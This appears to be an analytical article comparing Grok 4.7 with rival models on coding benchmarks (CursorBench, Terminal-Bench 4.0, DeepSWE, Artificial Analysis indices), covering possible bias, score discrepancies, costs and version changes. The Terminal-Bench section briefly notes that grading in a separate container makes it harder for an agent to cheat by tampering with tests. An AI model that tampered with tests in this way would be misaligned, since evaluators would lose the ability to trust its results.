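CursorBench and SWE-Marathon measure different work, so the 18-point gap on SWE-Marathon shouldn't be read as the size of Cursor's bias. SWE-Marathon has very long tasks, on which Grok 4.6 seems to have been weak anyway. The small gap on FrontierCode, which a competitor of Cursor runs, suggests that any advantage was modest. An advantage of a few points is plausible and could come from the training data, the harness, the tasks or leftover knowledge of Cursor's code.

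Grok 4.7 doesn't fit the pattern as well. It trailed Fable 5.1 by 5.5 points on CursorBench 4.0 but beat it by one point on DeepSWE.

### The case for trusting Cursor's table

In its promotional interview with Cursor's Nate Schmidt, Anthropic calls Cursor "an unusually neutral judge" because it supports every major model alongside its own. A company that makes money from many models has less reason to favour one.

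But Anthropic supplies models to Cursor, and the article promotes Fable 5, which had just set a record on CursorBench. Anthropic may have another interest. It restricted Claude in Windsurf, a rival coding tool, when OpenAI moved to buy that company, but kept Claude available in Cursor after the sale to SpaceX. IDC suggests access to SpaceX's computing power as a plausible reason. The interview doesn't mention SpaceX, so it is poor evidence about Cursor's neutrality under its new owner.

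The results are a better defence, because Cursor is evidently willing to publish tables in which its own model loses badly. Opus 5.5 led Cursor's later table for version 4.0 with 57.8%, and all seven models above Grok 4.7 on version 4.1 come from Google or Anthropic. This makes deliberate rigging unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a bias of two or three points, since Grok 4.7, which scored 48.6% on version 4.1, would also be behind those seven models with 46%.

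Keeping the tasks private reduces leaks to other developers, but it doesn't prevent leaks inside Cursor. The one leak Cursor has disclosed went into a model it was helping to train.

### Why outsiders can't rerun the test

To reproduce the scores, an outside laboratory would need the undisclosed grader and time limit, the requests, the codebase as it stood at the start of each task, and the version of the harness that Cursor used in September. Cursor has a commercial reason to withhold some of this, since much of the codebase is its own product.

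Anyone can run Grok 4.7 in Cursor on new tasks, which is a sensible way for a team to choose a model. Such a test doesn't check Cursor's score, because a different result could just mean that the new tasks were easier or harder.

Cursor could let an outside evaluator check the score without publishing the tasks. The evaluator could run the leading models in a second harness and grade the answers independently. It could also compare Grok's results on tasks from Cursor's codebase with those on similar tasks from a codebase neither company owns. If Grok 4.7 compared equally well with its rivals on both sets, familiarity with Cursor's code would be unlikely to explain its score.

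## Grok 4.7 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and DeepSWE

Anyone can download the tasks in Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE and run Grok 4.7 on them, which nobody outside Cursor can do with CursorBench. Neither test belongs to SpaceX. SpaceXAI included both in its launch table for Grok 4.7:

| Benchmark | Grok 4.7, extra high | Grok 4.6, high | GPT-5.6 Sol, max | Fable 5.1, max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 38.0% | 20.3% | 37.3% | 57.9% |
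| DeepSWE v1.1 | 71.0% (high effort) | 65.2% | 72.7% | 70.0% |

Grok 4.7 is about level with Fable 5.1 on DeepSWE but 20 points behind it on Terminal-Bench.

### How Terminal-Bench 4.0 works

Terminal-Bench tests whether an agent can do a job from the command line. The Laude Institute, a nonprofit that funds computing research, hosts it with Harbor, the project that develops the software that runs the tests. SpaceXAI helps pay for the leaderboard runs, as do OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Z.ai, according to the Terminal-Bench team. Version 4.0 came out in August 2026 and has 66 tasks in software, machine learning, science, operations, security, hardware and media.

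Epoch AI reproduces a task from the first version of the benchmark, released in 2025. The agent gets a file of measurements of the light scattered by a graphene sample when a laser shines on it. It has to fit curves to two peaks in the data and write each peak's position, width, height and offset in a fixed format. Test software then checks the numbers.

The tasks have since become much larger. According to the Terminal-Bench team, agents in version 3.0, on which 4.0 builds, hand in files such as trained models, chip designs, formal proofs, mechanical drawings and musical scores. The testing software copies these files out of the container (the isolated environment in which the agent worked) and checks them in a separate one, which makes it harder for an agent to cheat by tampering with the tests. Agents can use the internet but are instructed not to look for solutions to the task.

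In version 4.0 an agent may work for up to eight hours on any task. The organisers chose this limit by running the tasks with far more time and computing power than needed, then looking for a setting that didn't affect the scores. The best models now rarely run out of time.

### 38.0% or 37.6%

Snorkel AI, one of the benchmark's sponsors, gives Grok 4.7's leaderboard score as 37.6% on its page *Terminal-Bench 4.0*. Cursor gives the same score and credits SpaceXAI's announcement for its figures.

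Every score on the leaderboard matches a whole number of successes out of 330, which is five attempts at each of the 66 tasks. Grok 4.7's 37.6% is 124 successes, and GPT-5.6 Sol's 37.3% is 123. SpaceXAI's figure of 38.0% doesn't match any whole number, because 125 successes are 37.9% and 126 are 38.2%. SpaceXAI may have rounded 37.6% to 38% and then written it as 38.0%. Or it may have left out a few failed attempts, for example because of server errors, as 124 successes out of 326 would be 38.0%.

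The discrepancy is too small to matter, and the other three scores in SpaceXAI's row match the leaderboard. The leaderboard gives a margin of ±3.5 points for Grok 4.7, so its lead of one successful attempt over GPT-5.6 Sol is not meaningful.

### A large improvement, but not a cheap one

Grok 4.7 scored 17.3 points higher than Grok 4.6 on the leaderboard, nearly doubling its predecessor's score. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 (high) vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)* also reports a low score for Grok 4.6, at 21%. The full run cost almost the same for both models, at $3,600 for Grok 4.6 and $3,700 for Grok 4.7.

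Some of the improvement may come from the effort setting, since Grok 4.7 ran at extra high and Grok 4.6 at high. Its effect varies a lot between tests. In the Grok 4.6 model card, SpaceXAI reports that raising it from high to extra high added 1.1 points on DeepSWE but 7.0 on EEBench, a test of electrical engineering. Even a seven-point effect would leave an improvement of about ten points.

Grok 4.7 compares less well with its rivals, ranking tenth of the 23 models Snorkel AI lists, or sixth excluding later releases. The table shows the models above it at its release, with GPT-5.6 Sol for comparison.

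| Model and setting | Score | Cost of the full run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, max | 58.2% | $3,300 |
| Fable 5.1, max | 57.9% | $6,200 |
| Opus 5, extra high | 53.9% | $6,100 |
| Fable 5, max | 44.5% | $7,300 |
| GLM-5.3, max | 41.8% | $2,700 |
| **Grok 4.7, extra high** | **37.6%** | **$3,700** |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 37.3% | $2,500 |

GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model missing from Cursor's table, scored 20.6 points higher than Grok 4.7 and cost $400 less. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 also scored higher for less money, though its lead is small enough to be due to chance. On these results, Grok 4.7 was not on the price-performance frontier of models available at its release.

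GPT-5.6 Sol cost 37% more than Grok 4.7 on CursorBench 4.0, but Grok 4.7 was the more expensive of the two on Terminal-Bench, by 48%. Eight days after Grok 4.7 came out, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which matched Astra's 58.2% for about $600.

### Why scores on different versions can't be compared

Version 4.0 is a revision of version 3.0, which had 74 tasks. The organisers removed eight of them:

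- two that were saturated
- two that models refused to do
- two whose solutions were public
- two with unresolved quality or compatibility problems

The organisers counted a task as saturated if every size of model in every family of the latest generation solved it in all five attempts. Such a task adds the same amount to every model's score, so it doesn't help rank them. Suppose a model solves 30 of 74 tasks, or 40.5%. If the organisers remove two tasks that every model solves, its score falls to 28 of 72, or 38.9%, even though the model hasn't changed.

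The organisers also fixed 19 of the remaining tasks and changed the time limits, so even scores from 3.0 and 4.0 shouldn't be compared directly.

The difference from version 2.1 is much greater. That version, released in May 2026, has 89 older and easier tasks, and the organisers replaced the whole set for 3.0. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* records a score of 79.3% for Grok 4.5, which scored only 12.4% on 4.0. Grok 4.7 scored 37.6% on 4.0, three times as high as Grok 4.5 on the same version. Comparing this score with Grok 4.5's 79.3% on 2.1 would wrongly suggest that the newer model is half as capable.

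Converting scores from one version to the other wouldn't work either, because the gaps between models changed. Grok 4.5 was 0.9 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Terra on version 2.1 and 9.1 points behind it on 4.0. The harness could explain part of that change, since Grok 4.5 ran in Cursor's command-line tool on 2.1 and in Grok Build on 4.0.

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Version 2.1 fixed them, which raised scores by up to 12 points but barely changed the ranking of the 19 agents.

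In Terminal-Bench's version numbers, a new first digit now means that agents have to redo the tasks, while a new second digit means that testers only have to regrade the existing work. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* already lists a version 4.1, with the same 66 tasks and updated checks, so Grok 4.7's score could change without the model redoing any tasks.

### How DeepSWE works

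DeepSWE tests whether an agent can make a substantial change to an existing program. Datacurve, a company that produces coding data for AI developers, runs it. The benchmark has 113 tasks from 91 open-source projects in five programming languages.

Datacurve writes the tasks from scratch instead of collecting old bug reports, and it doesn't contribute the solutions to the projects. A model therefore can't have memorised an official fix from the project's public history. Datacurve says the reference solutions average 668 lines of code, compared with 120 for SWE-bench Pro.

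Each task is a folder containing a written request, a copy of the project, hidden tests and a reference solution. If the program that emailed its reports late were one of the projects, the request might be to make every schedule keep its local time. The hidden tests might set up a weekly nine o'clock report in February and check that it still goes out at nine in April.

The agent commits its changes when it finishes. Software then copies only those changes into a fresh container and runs the hidden tests, as Datacurve's *DeepSWE* explains. The tests check what the program does, so an agent can organise its code differently from the reference solution and still pass. All models on the public leaderboard use mini-swe-agent, a simple harness.

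Agents have no internet access, and each configuration attempts the full set four times. According to Epoch AI, an attempt fails if the agent runs out of time or fills its context window. Datacurve sets the limits separately for each task. Most runs seem far shorter than Terminal-Bench's eight hours, since a group of older models on the leaderboard averaged 17 to 57 minutes per task.

### Why the DeepSWE score is at high effort

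SpaceXAI marks Grok 4.7's 71.0% with an asterisk because the model ran at high effort, while the other scores in its column are from runs at extra high. The company doesn't say why the effort level differs or who ran the test.

A run at extra high may not have finished in time for the launch, or extra high may have done no better, perhaps because more attempts ran out of time or context. The 71.0% is slightly high if SpaceXAI had both results and chose the better one, but it may understate what Grok 4.7 can do if SpaceXAI had only one. Going by Grok 4.6, the difference is probably a point or two.

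Because of the lower setting, DeepSWE is the only row of the launch table that compares Grok 4.7 and Grok 4.6 at equal effort. Grok 4.7 scores 5.8 points higher than Grok 4.6's 65.2%. SpaceXAI had reported 65.9% for Grok 4.6 in August, which would make the improvement 5.1 points, and the company hasn't explained the change.

The rivals' scores in this row also call for some caution. GPT-5.6 Sol's 72.7% matches the figure OpenAI published when it launched GPT-5.6, according to LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*. Fable 5.1's 70.0% is the same score SpaceXAI listed for the older Fable 5 in August. That may be a coincidence, or SpaceXAI may have reused the old number.

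Results from different testers can differ by more than the gaps in this row. LLM Reference lists a score of 68.8% that Anthropic reported on 24 July. The score is presumably for Opus 5, which Anthropic released that day. SpaceXAI's model card lists 74.0% for Opus 5. Grok 4.7, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5.1 are within 2.7 points of one another, or about three tasks out of 113, so their order on DeepSWE is mostly noise.

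### Does task length explain the gap on Terminal-Bench?

Grok 4.7 scores 20 points below Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench. That is about 13 of the 66 tasks, too many to be due to chance. An obvious explanation is that Terminal-Bench tasks take longer and Grok 4.7 does worse as tasks get longer.

Length alone can't produce this pattern, though. Suppose that a Terminal-Bench task is like *k* DeepSWE tasks in a row, and that one failure ruins the whole job. A model that scores *p* on DeepSWE would then score

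*p*^*k*

on Terminal-Bench. Grok 4.7's results fit *k* = 2.86, because 0.71^2.86 is about 0.376. Fable 5.1, with 70.0% on DeepSWE, should then get 36% on Terminal-Bench. It got 57.9%, for which it would have needed about 83% on DeepSWE. Two models that are equally reliable on short jobs should remain about equal on longer jobs of the same kind.

Length could still matter if long tasks need skills that shorter ones hardly test, such as keeping track of a plan for hours or noticing an early mistake. Grok 4.6's results provide some evidence for this. Its score fell from 26.0% on Terminal-Bench 3.0 to 20.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, while Fable 5's rose from 34.1% to 44.5%. Fable 5 may have made better use of the longer time limits. But the organisers also removed two tasks that models refused to do, which would help a model that often refuses, and repaired many others.

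Other models' results suggest a different explanation, that DeepSWE does not distinguish well between strong models. The table adds two models that Datacurve tested on DeepSWE.

| Model | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | 58.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.8% | 19.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.7% | 37.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.0% | 37.6% |
| Fable 5.1 | 70.0% | 57.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 65.2% | 20.3% |

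GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash are 0.3 points apart on DeepSWE but 39.1 points apart on Terminal-Bench. GPT-5.6 Sol has almost the same scores as Grok 4.7 on both benchmarks, so a good DeepSWE score with a much weaker Terminal-Bench score is common and needs no explanation specific to Grok. Grok 4.7 matches Fable 5.1 on DeepSWE, but this is weak evidence that it is as good a programmer.

Differences in subject matter may also contribute. DeepSWE consists entirely of changes to software projects, which Grok's training with Cursor emphasised, while Terminal-Bench includes science, hardware and media. A model could be excellent at changing software and mediocre at those other subjects. Internet access might also favour Fable 5.1, if that model is better at finding and using documentation.

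The effect of the harness is harder to assess. On Terminal-Bench, Grok 4.7 ran in Grok Build and Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code, so the different harnesses could account for some of the gap. Grok should benefit from its maker's own harness, since Grok 4.5 did worse on DeepSWE when the testers switched to the shared one, but Claude Code might help Fable 5.1 more. Effort can't explain the gap, because Grok 4.7 did worse against Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench even though it ran at the higher effort setting there.

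The Terminal-Bench organisers publish their 4.0 data on the Harbor Hub. To test the length explanation, researchers could group the 66 tasks by how long successful agents took and compare Grok 4.7 with Fable 5.1 on each group. If the gap is small on the quick tasks and large on the slow ones, length is probably important. If the gap is instead concentrated in a few subjects, Grok 4.7 more likely lacks knowledge of those subjects.

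## How independent evaluators ranked Grok 4.7

Artificial Analysis runs AI models on benchmarks itself and combines the results into indices. In late November 2026, Grok 4.7 scored 42 on its Coding Agent Index, 10 points below Fable 5.1 and 16 below Opus 5.5. On its broader Intelligence Index, which also covers office work, science and general knowledge, Grok 4.7 ranked no higher than seventh by the end of October.

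### What goes into the Coding Agent Index

The index is the plain average of three benchmark scores, according to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks*:

- FrontierCode-AA 2.0, the company's own run of Cognition's test, has 132 tasks in which the agent changes a real project.
- Terminal-Bench 4.1 has the 66 command-line tasks described earlier, with updated checks.
- SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA has 124 questions about existing codebases. The agent reads the code and explains how it works.

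Each agent attempts every task three times. Artificial Analysis averages the three scores for each task, then averages across tasks. On Terminal-Bench and SWE-Atlas, an attempt either passes or fails. On FrontierCode, an attempt scores zero if it fails any of the essential checks, and between 70% and 100% if it passes them all. Grok 4.7's FrontierCode score of 30 therefore means that between 30% and 43% of its attempts passed every essential check.

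Because the index weights its benchmarks equally, individual tasks carry different weights. Solving one more Terminal-Bench task on all three attempts adds half a point to the index, while one more FrontierCode task adds at most a quarter of a point. Weakness at command-line work therefore lowers an agent's score heavily.

### Grok 4.7's score of 42

Artificial Analysis ran Grok 4.7 at extra high effort in Grok Build and Anthropic's models in Claude Code. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Code vs. Grok Build* gives results for 16 combinations of model, effort level and harness, including these:

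| Model and setting | Harness | Index | FrontierCode | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Atlas | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, extra high | Claude Code | 58 | 49 | 64 | 62 | $15.47 |
| Opus 5.5, max | Claude Code | 58 | 44 | 65 | 66 | $12.61 |
| Sonnet 5.5, max | Claude Code | 56 | 39 | 66 | 64 | $11.40 |
| Fable 5.1, max | Claude Code | 52 | 33 | 58 | 66 | $11.70 |
| Fable 5.2, low | Claude Code | 48 | 31 | 53 | 60 | $2.49 |
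| **Grok 4.7, extra high** | **Grok Build** | **42** | **30** | **32** | **63** | **$15.35** |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, max | Claude Code | 39 | 19 | 42 | 56 | $0.58 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, max | Grok Build | 35 | 17 | 33 | 56 | $0.59 |
| Haiku 5.5, max | Claude Code | 30 | 23 | 32 | 34 | $2.25 |

Grok 4.7 ranks ninth of the 16 results. All eight above it are from Anthropic's models, and the nearest is Fable 5.2 at low effort. GLM-5.3-Flash, a cheap model from Z.ai, is just below it. This ranking leaves out OpenAI's and Google's strongest models, which run in other harnesses, so it isn't Grok 4.7's rank on the whole index. Gemini 4 Neon, for example, scores 59.

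Grok 4.7's three-point lead over GLM-5.3-Flash is weak evidence that it is better at this kind of task, because its index score has a standard error of about 2.7 points if the tasks are a random sample of possible tasks. The ten-point gap between Grok 4.7 and Fable 5.1 is less likely to be due to chance.

Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, accounts for about four fifths of that gap. Grok 4.7 trails Fable 5.1 by 26 points on Terminal-Bench and by three each on FrontierCode and SWE-Atlas. Without Terminal-Bench, Grok 4.7 would average 46.5 and Fable 5.1 would average 49.5.

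The Terminal-Bench leaderboard left open whether the harness explains Grok 4.7's poor result there, but the table offers some evidence. Artificial Analysis ran two models in both harnesses. GLM-5.3-Flash scored nine points lower on Terminal-Bench in Grok Build than in Claude Code, while GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, scored seven points higher (17 against 10). Differences of that size could reorder neighbouring models, but they are much smaller than the 26-point gap and don't consistently favour either harness. Grok 4.7 might still do better in Claude Code than in Grok Build, but it would need an unusually large gain to catch up.

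### Is Cursor kinder to Grok than Artificial Analysis is?

Grok 4.6 came closer to Anthropic's larger models on CursorBench than on outside tests. The Coding Agent Index shows the same pattern for Grok 4.7. It trails Opus 5.5 by 9.5 points on CursorBench 4.1 and by 16 on the Coding Agent Index. It trails Sonnet 5.5 by 5.8 and 14 points, respectively.

Haiku 5.5's results are evidence against a general bias towards Grok in Cursor's benchmark. Haiku almost ties with Grok 4.7 on CursorBench 4.1 but scores 12 points lower on the index, mainly because it did badly on SWE-Atlas. A general bias should have made Haiku trail Grok by more on CursorBench than on the index.

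Points on different tests aren't equivalent, so none of these differences measures a bias directly. The mixed result suggests that the choice of tasks matters more than who owns the test. Artificial Analysis gives a third of its index to Terminal-Bench, where Grok 4.7 is weak, and a third to questions about code, where it is about as good as any model in the table.

### Similar bills for Grok 4.7 and Fable 5.2

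Grok 4.7 cost $15.35 per task on the Coding Agent Index, 12 cents less than Fable 5.2 at the same effort level. Grok 4.7's tokens were much cheaper, averaging 90 cents per million compared with $1.59 for Fable 5.2. But it used 17.1 million tokens per task, compared with Fable 5.2's 9.75 million, which offset almost all of the savings.

Grok 4.7 used more tokens than Fable 5.2 because it took more turns, 174 per task compared with 95. Both used roughly 100,000 tokens per turn. Grok 4.7 still finished sooner, in 37 minutes compared with 53 for Fable 5.2.

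SpaceXAI's surcharge on long conversations probably added several dollars to the bill. With 95% of its input cached, Grok 4.7's 17.1 million tokens would cost

17.1 × (0.95 × $0.50 + 0.05 × $2) = $9.83

at the starting rates. Output would have to make up the remaining $5.52, which would take 920,000 output tokens per task. That is more than ten times what Artificial Analysis counted for the model on its Intelligence Index. A better explanation is that many requests were long enough to trigger the surcharge.

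Six of the eight Anthropic results that scored higher than Grok 4.7 also cost less. Fable 5.2 at low effort scored six points higher at about a sixth of the cost, and took 13 minutes. This puts Grok 4.7 off the price-performance frontier here, as it is on CursorBench 4.1. Most of these models came out after September, but Fable 5.1, which was available by the end of that month, also scored higher at a lower cost.

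### Running a test again and copying its results

Artificial Analysis' results are useful partly because it ran the models itself. On FrontierCode 2.0, it scored Grok 4.7 at 30 and Opus 5.5 at 44, close to the 28.6% and 45.5% that Cognition reported. Because two testers with different commercial interests got nearly the same results, an error by either is unlikely to explain Grok 4.7's low score.

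The scores agree less closely on Terminal-Bench. Grok 4.7 scored 37.6% on the benchmark's leaderboard, which used version 4.0, and 32% in Artificial Analysis's test of version 4.1, also in Grok Build. Fable 5.1 scored 58% in both. Grok 4.7's drop is about as large as chance could produce with three to five attempts per task. The updated checks in 4.1 may also have rejected some Grok solutions that the old ones accepted.

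Nobody has independently measured Grok 4.7 on CursorBench. Epoch AI and LLMReference both copy Cursor's figures, so the 46.3% on all three websites comes from one measurement. If one run has a typical error of 3 points, averaging two independent runs reduces the error to about 2.1 points, but averaging a run with a copy of itself leaves it at 3. Copies also repeat any problem with the grader, the harness or the training data.

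Epoch AI's own ranking, the Epoch Capabilities Index, is somewhere in between. It estimates one ability score for each model from its results on many benchmarks, using an S-shaped curve for each benchmark. In the usual form of such a model, the expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The curve makes it possible to compare models that took different tests, provided that the tests overlap.

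Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for each model in its index. Some come from its own runs, others from benchmark makers and independent leaderboards, and some older ones from AI companies' reports. Epoch AI acknowledges that companies may pick flattering results, and uses its own runs to reduce the effect. The index combines these results carefully, but unlike Artificial Analysis' results, a model's rank is not based on a fresh test. The index also measures general ability, so a model that specializes in coding could rank low.

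### The Intelligence Index

Version 5 of the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced on 27 October, weights four areas equally.

| Area | Tests and weights |
|---|---|
| Office work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

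Opus 5.5 led with 58, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. The top five models were all from Anthropic or OpenAI, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was sixth with 50. Grok 4.7 was therefore seventh or lower, with a score of 50 at most.

The index is a poor guide to coding in particular. The 26-point gap between Grok 4.7 and Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench moves the index by only 2.6 points, which a model could offset with better answers to physics questions.

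AA-Briefcase, one of Artificial Analysis's office tests, gives a model projects that would take people weeks, with many linked tasks and thousands of source files. SpaceXAI's launch table lists Elo scores of 1,678 for Fable 5.1, 1,657 for Grok 4.7, 1,546 for Grok 4.6 and 1,487 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test set is private, so the scores presumably come from Artificial Analysis.

An Elo score expresses how often one competitor beats another. On the usual scale, a lead of *d* points corresponds to a win rate of

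1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Fable 5.1's 21-point lead would mean that graders prefer its work to Grok 4.7's only 53% of the time. They would prefer Grok 4.7's work to that of Grok 4.6 in 65% of comparisons.

Grok 4.7 nearly matches Fable 5.1 on long office projects but does much worse on long command-line tasks, so the gap between them probably depends more on the kind of work than on its length.

The Intelligence Index is also the source of a misleading statistic about Grok 4.7, its 29% hallucination rate on the factual questions in AA-Omniscience. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right. The rest are mostly questions it declined to answer. *Grok 4.7 Agents Score 46.3% Coding, 19.6% Legal Success* (Cross, 2026) misreads the rate to mean that the model invents things nearly one time in three.

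Grok 4.6's figures confirm this reading. It got 48% of the questions right, and 34% of the remaining 52% makes 17.7% wrong. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones gives 30.3, which rounds to the 30 that Artificial Analysis published. By the same calculation, Grok 4.7 got about 15% of the questions wrong, a small improvement. Since the test involves no long tasks, this result doesn't explain failures in multi-hour coding as Cross suggests.

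### Did Grok 4.7 use twice as many tokens?

According to Cross, Artificial Analysis found that Grok 4.7 wrote 81,000 output tokens per Intelligence Index task, more than twice Grok 4.6's 36,000 and three times GPT-6 Astra's 27,000. The figure for Grok 4.6 also appears in Artificial Analysis' Japanese comparison page, *Grok 4.6 (high)とClaude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)*.

The numbers are right, but the comparison is uneven because Grok 4.7 ran at extra high effort and Grok 4.6 at high. *Grok 4.7: Same Price as Grok 4.6, Higher Cost per Task* (Digital Matters, 2026) cites Artificial Analysis' figures of $3.74 per task for Grok 4.7 at extra high and $1.86 for Grok 4.6 at high. When both models ran at high, Grok 4.7 cost about 47% more than Grok 4.6, bringing its cost to about $2.73 per task. The new model therefore accounts for about 87 cents of the $1.88 difference, and the higher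 effort accounts for the other $1.01.

Most of the $1.88 increase in cost must come from input, as it did on CursorBench, although Digital Matters attributes it to output tokens. The additional 45,000 output tokens cost 27 cents at the standard price. Even if Artificial Analysis had paid the doubled rate for all of Grok 4.7's output, output would account for only 76 cents of the increase.

At high effort, Grok 4.7 was slightly cheaper to run than Grok 4.6 on CursorBench 4.0 but 61% more expensive on 4.1. Artificial Analysis' 47% increase is much closer to the 4.1 result, so someone switching from Grok 4.6 should expect a bigger bill.

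### Grok 4.6 went from 61 to 31

A score on the Intelligence Index means little without its date and version. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Grok 4.6 a score of 61 on 12 August, the day it was released, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and just behind Fable 5 at 62 and Opus 5 at 63. *Grok 4.6 vs Claude Sonnet 5*, also from Artificial Analysis, shows that this score was for high effort. The model scored 44 on version 4.3 of the index. It scores 31 on version 5.0.2 at extra high effort, and Artificial Analysis now calls it below average because the median for comparable models is 44.

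The higher effort level should have helped Grok 4.6, if it had any effect, but the index itself had changed. On 4 September, between the launches of Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a science test that had become too easy, and added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, a test of questions about long documents. Grok 4.6 scored only 17% on GDP.pdf. Replacing a test that has a 10% weight and a score of 95% with an equally weighted test on which the model scores 17% would lower the index by 7.8 points.

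Grok 4.6 fell in rank as well, from third or fourth place to below the median, partly because of newer models. Version 5 also removed two tests that suited it. Grok 4.6 had scored 80% on AA-LCR, and in August it had ranked behind only Opus 5 on GDPval-AA. The new tests don't explain the fall in rank, because they lower every model's score.

Another possible explanation for Grok 4.6's decline is that it had benefited from familiarity with public tests. Version 5 bases 60% of the index on private tests or hidden answers, which are harder for developers to train towards, so a model with that advantage would fall further than others. The removal of the tests it did best on would explain Grok 4.6's decline equally well.

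The Coding Agent Index has changed in the same way. An earlier version, 1.4, combined DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-Atlas, according to *编程智能体基准测试*, the Chinese edition of Artificial Analysis' coding page. Replacing Grok 4.7's FrontierCode score with its 71.0% on DeepSWE would raise its index from 42 to 55. The same substitution would raise Fable 5.1's from 52 to 65, so the gap would stay about the same.

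### Musk's claim to third place

Musk reportedly said that Grok 4.7 puts SpaceXAI third in agentic coding, after Anthropic and OpenAI. This ranking is by company, so Anthropic counts once even if several of its models are ahead of Grok 4.7.

The summary was reasonable in September. SpaceXAI was second on CursorBench 4.0, although that table didn't include OpenAI's best model. It was fourth on Terminal-Bench 4.0, behind Z.ai, and fourth on DeepSWE, behind Google, but both gaps were small enough to be chance. Only Anthropic, and perhaps OpenAI, was ahead of SpaceXAI on all three tests.

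In October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon ranked above Grok 4.7 on the Intelligence Index and CursorBench, but not on FrontierCode 2.0. In November, Gemini 4 Neon led Grok 4.7 by about 17 points on both the Coding Agent Index and CursorBench 4.1.

OpenAI is also still ahead of SpaceXAI, with GPT-6 Astra leading Grok 4.7 by wide margins on FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench 4.0. SpaceXAI is therefore no higher than fourth in December, and it may be lower, because Meta's Muse Wonder beat Grok 4.7 on CursorBench 4.0 and Z.ai's small GLM-5.3-Flash is only three points behind Grok 4.7 on the Coding Agent Index.
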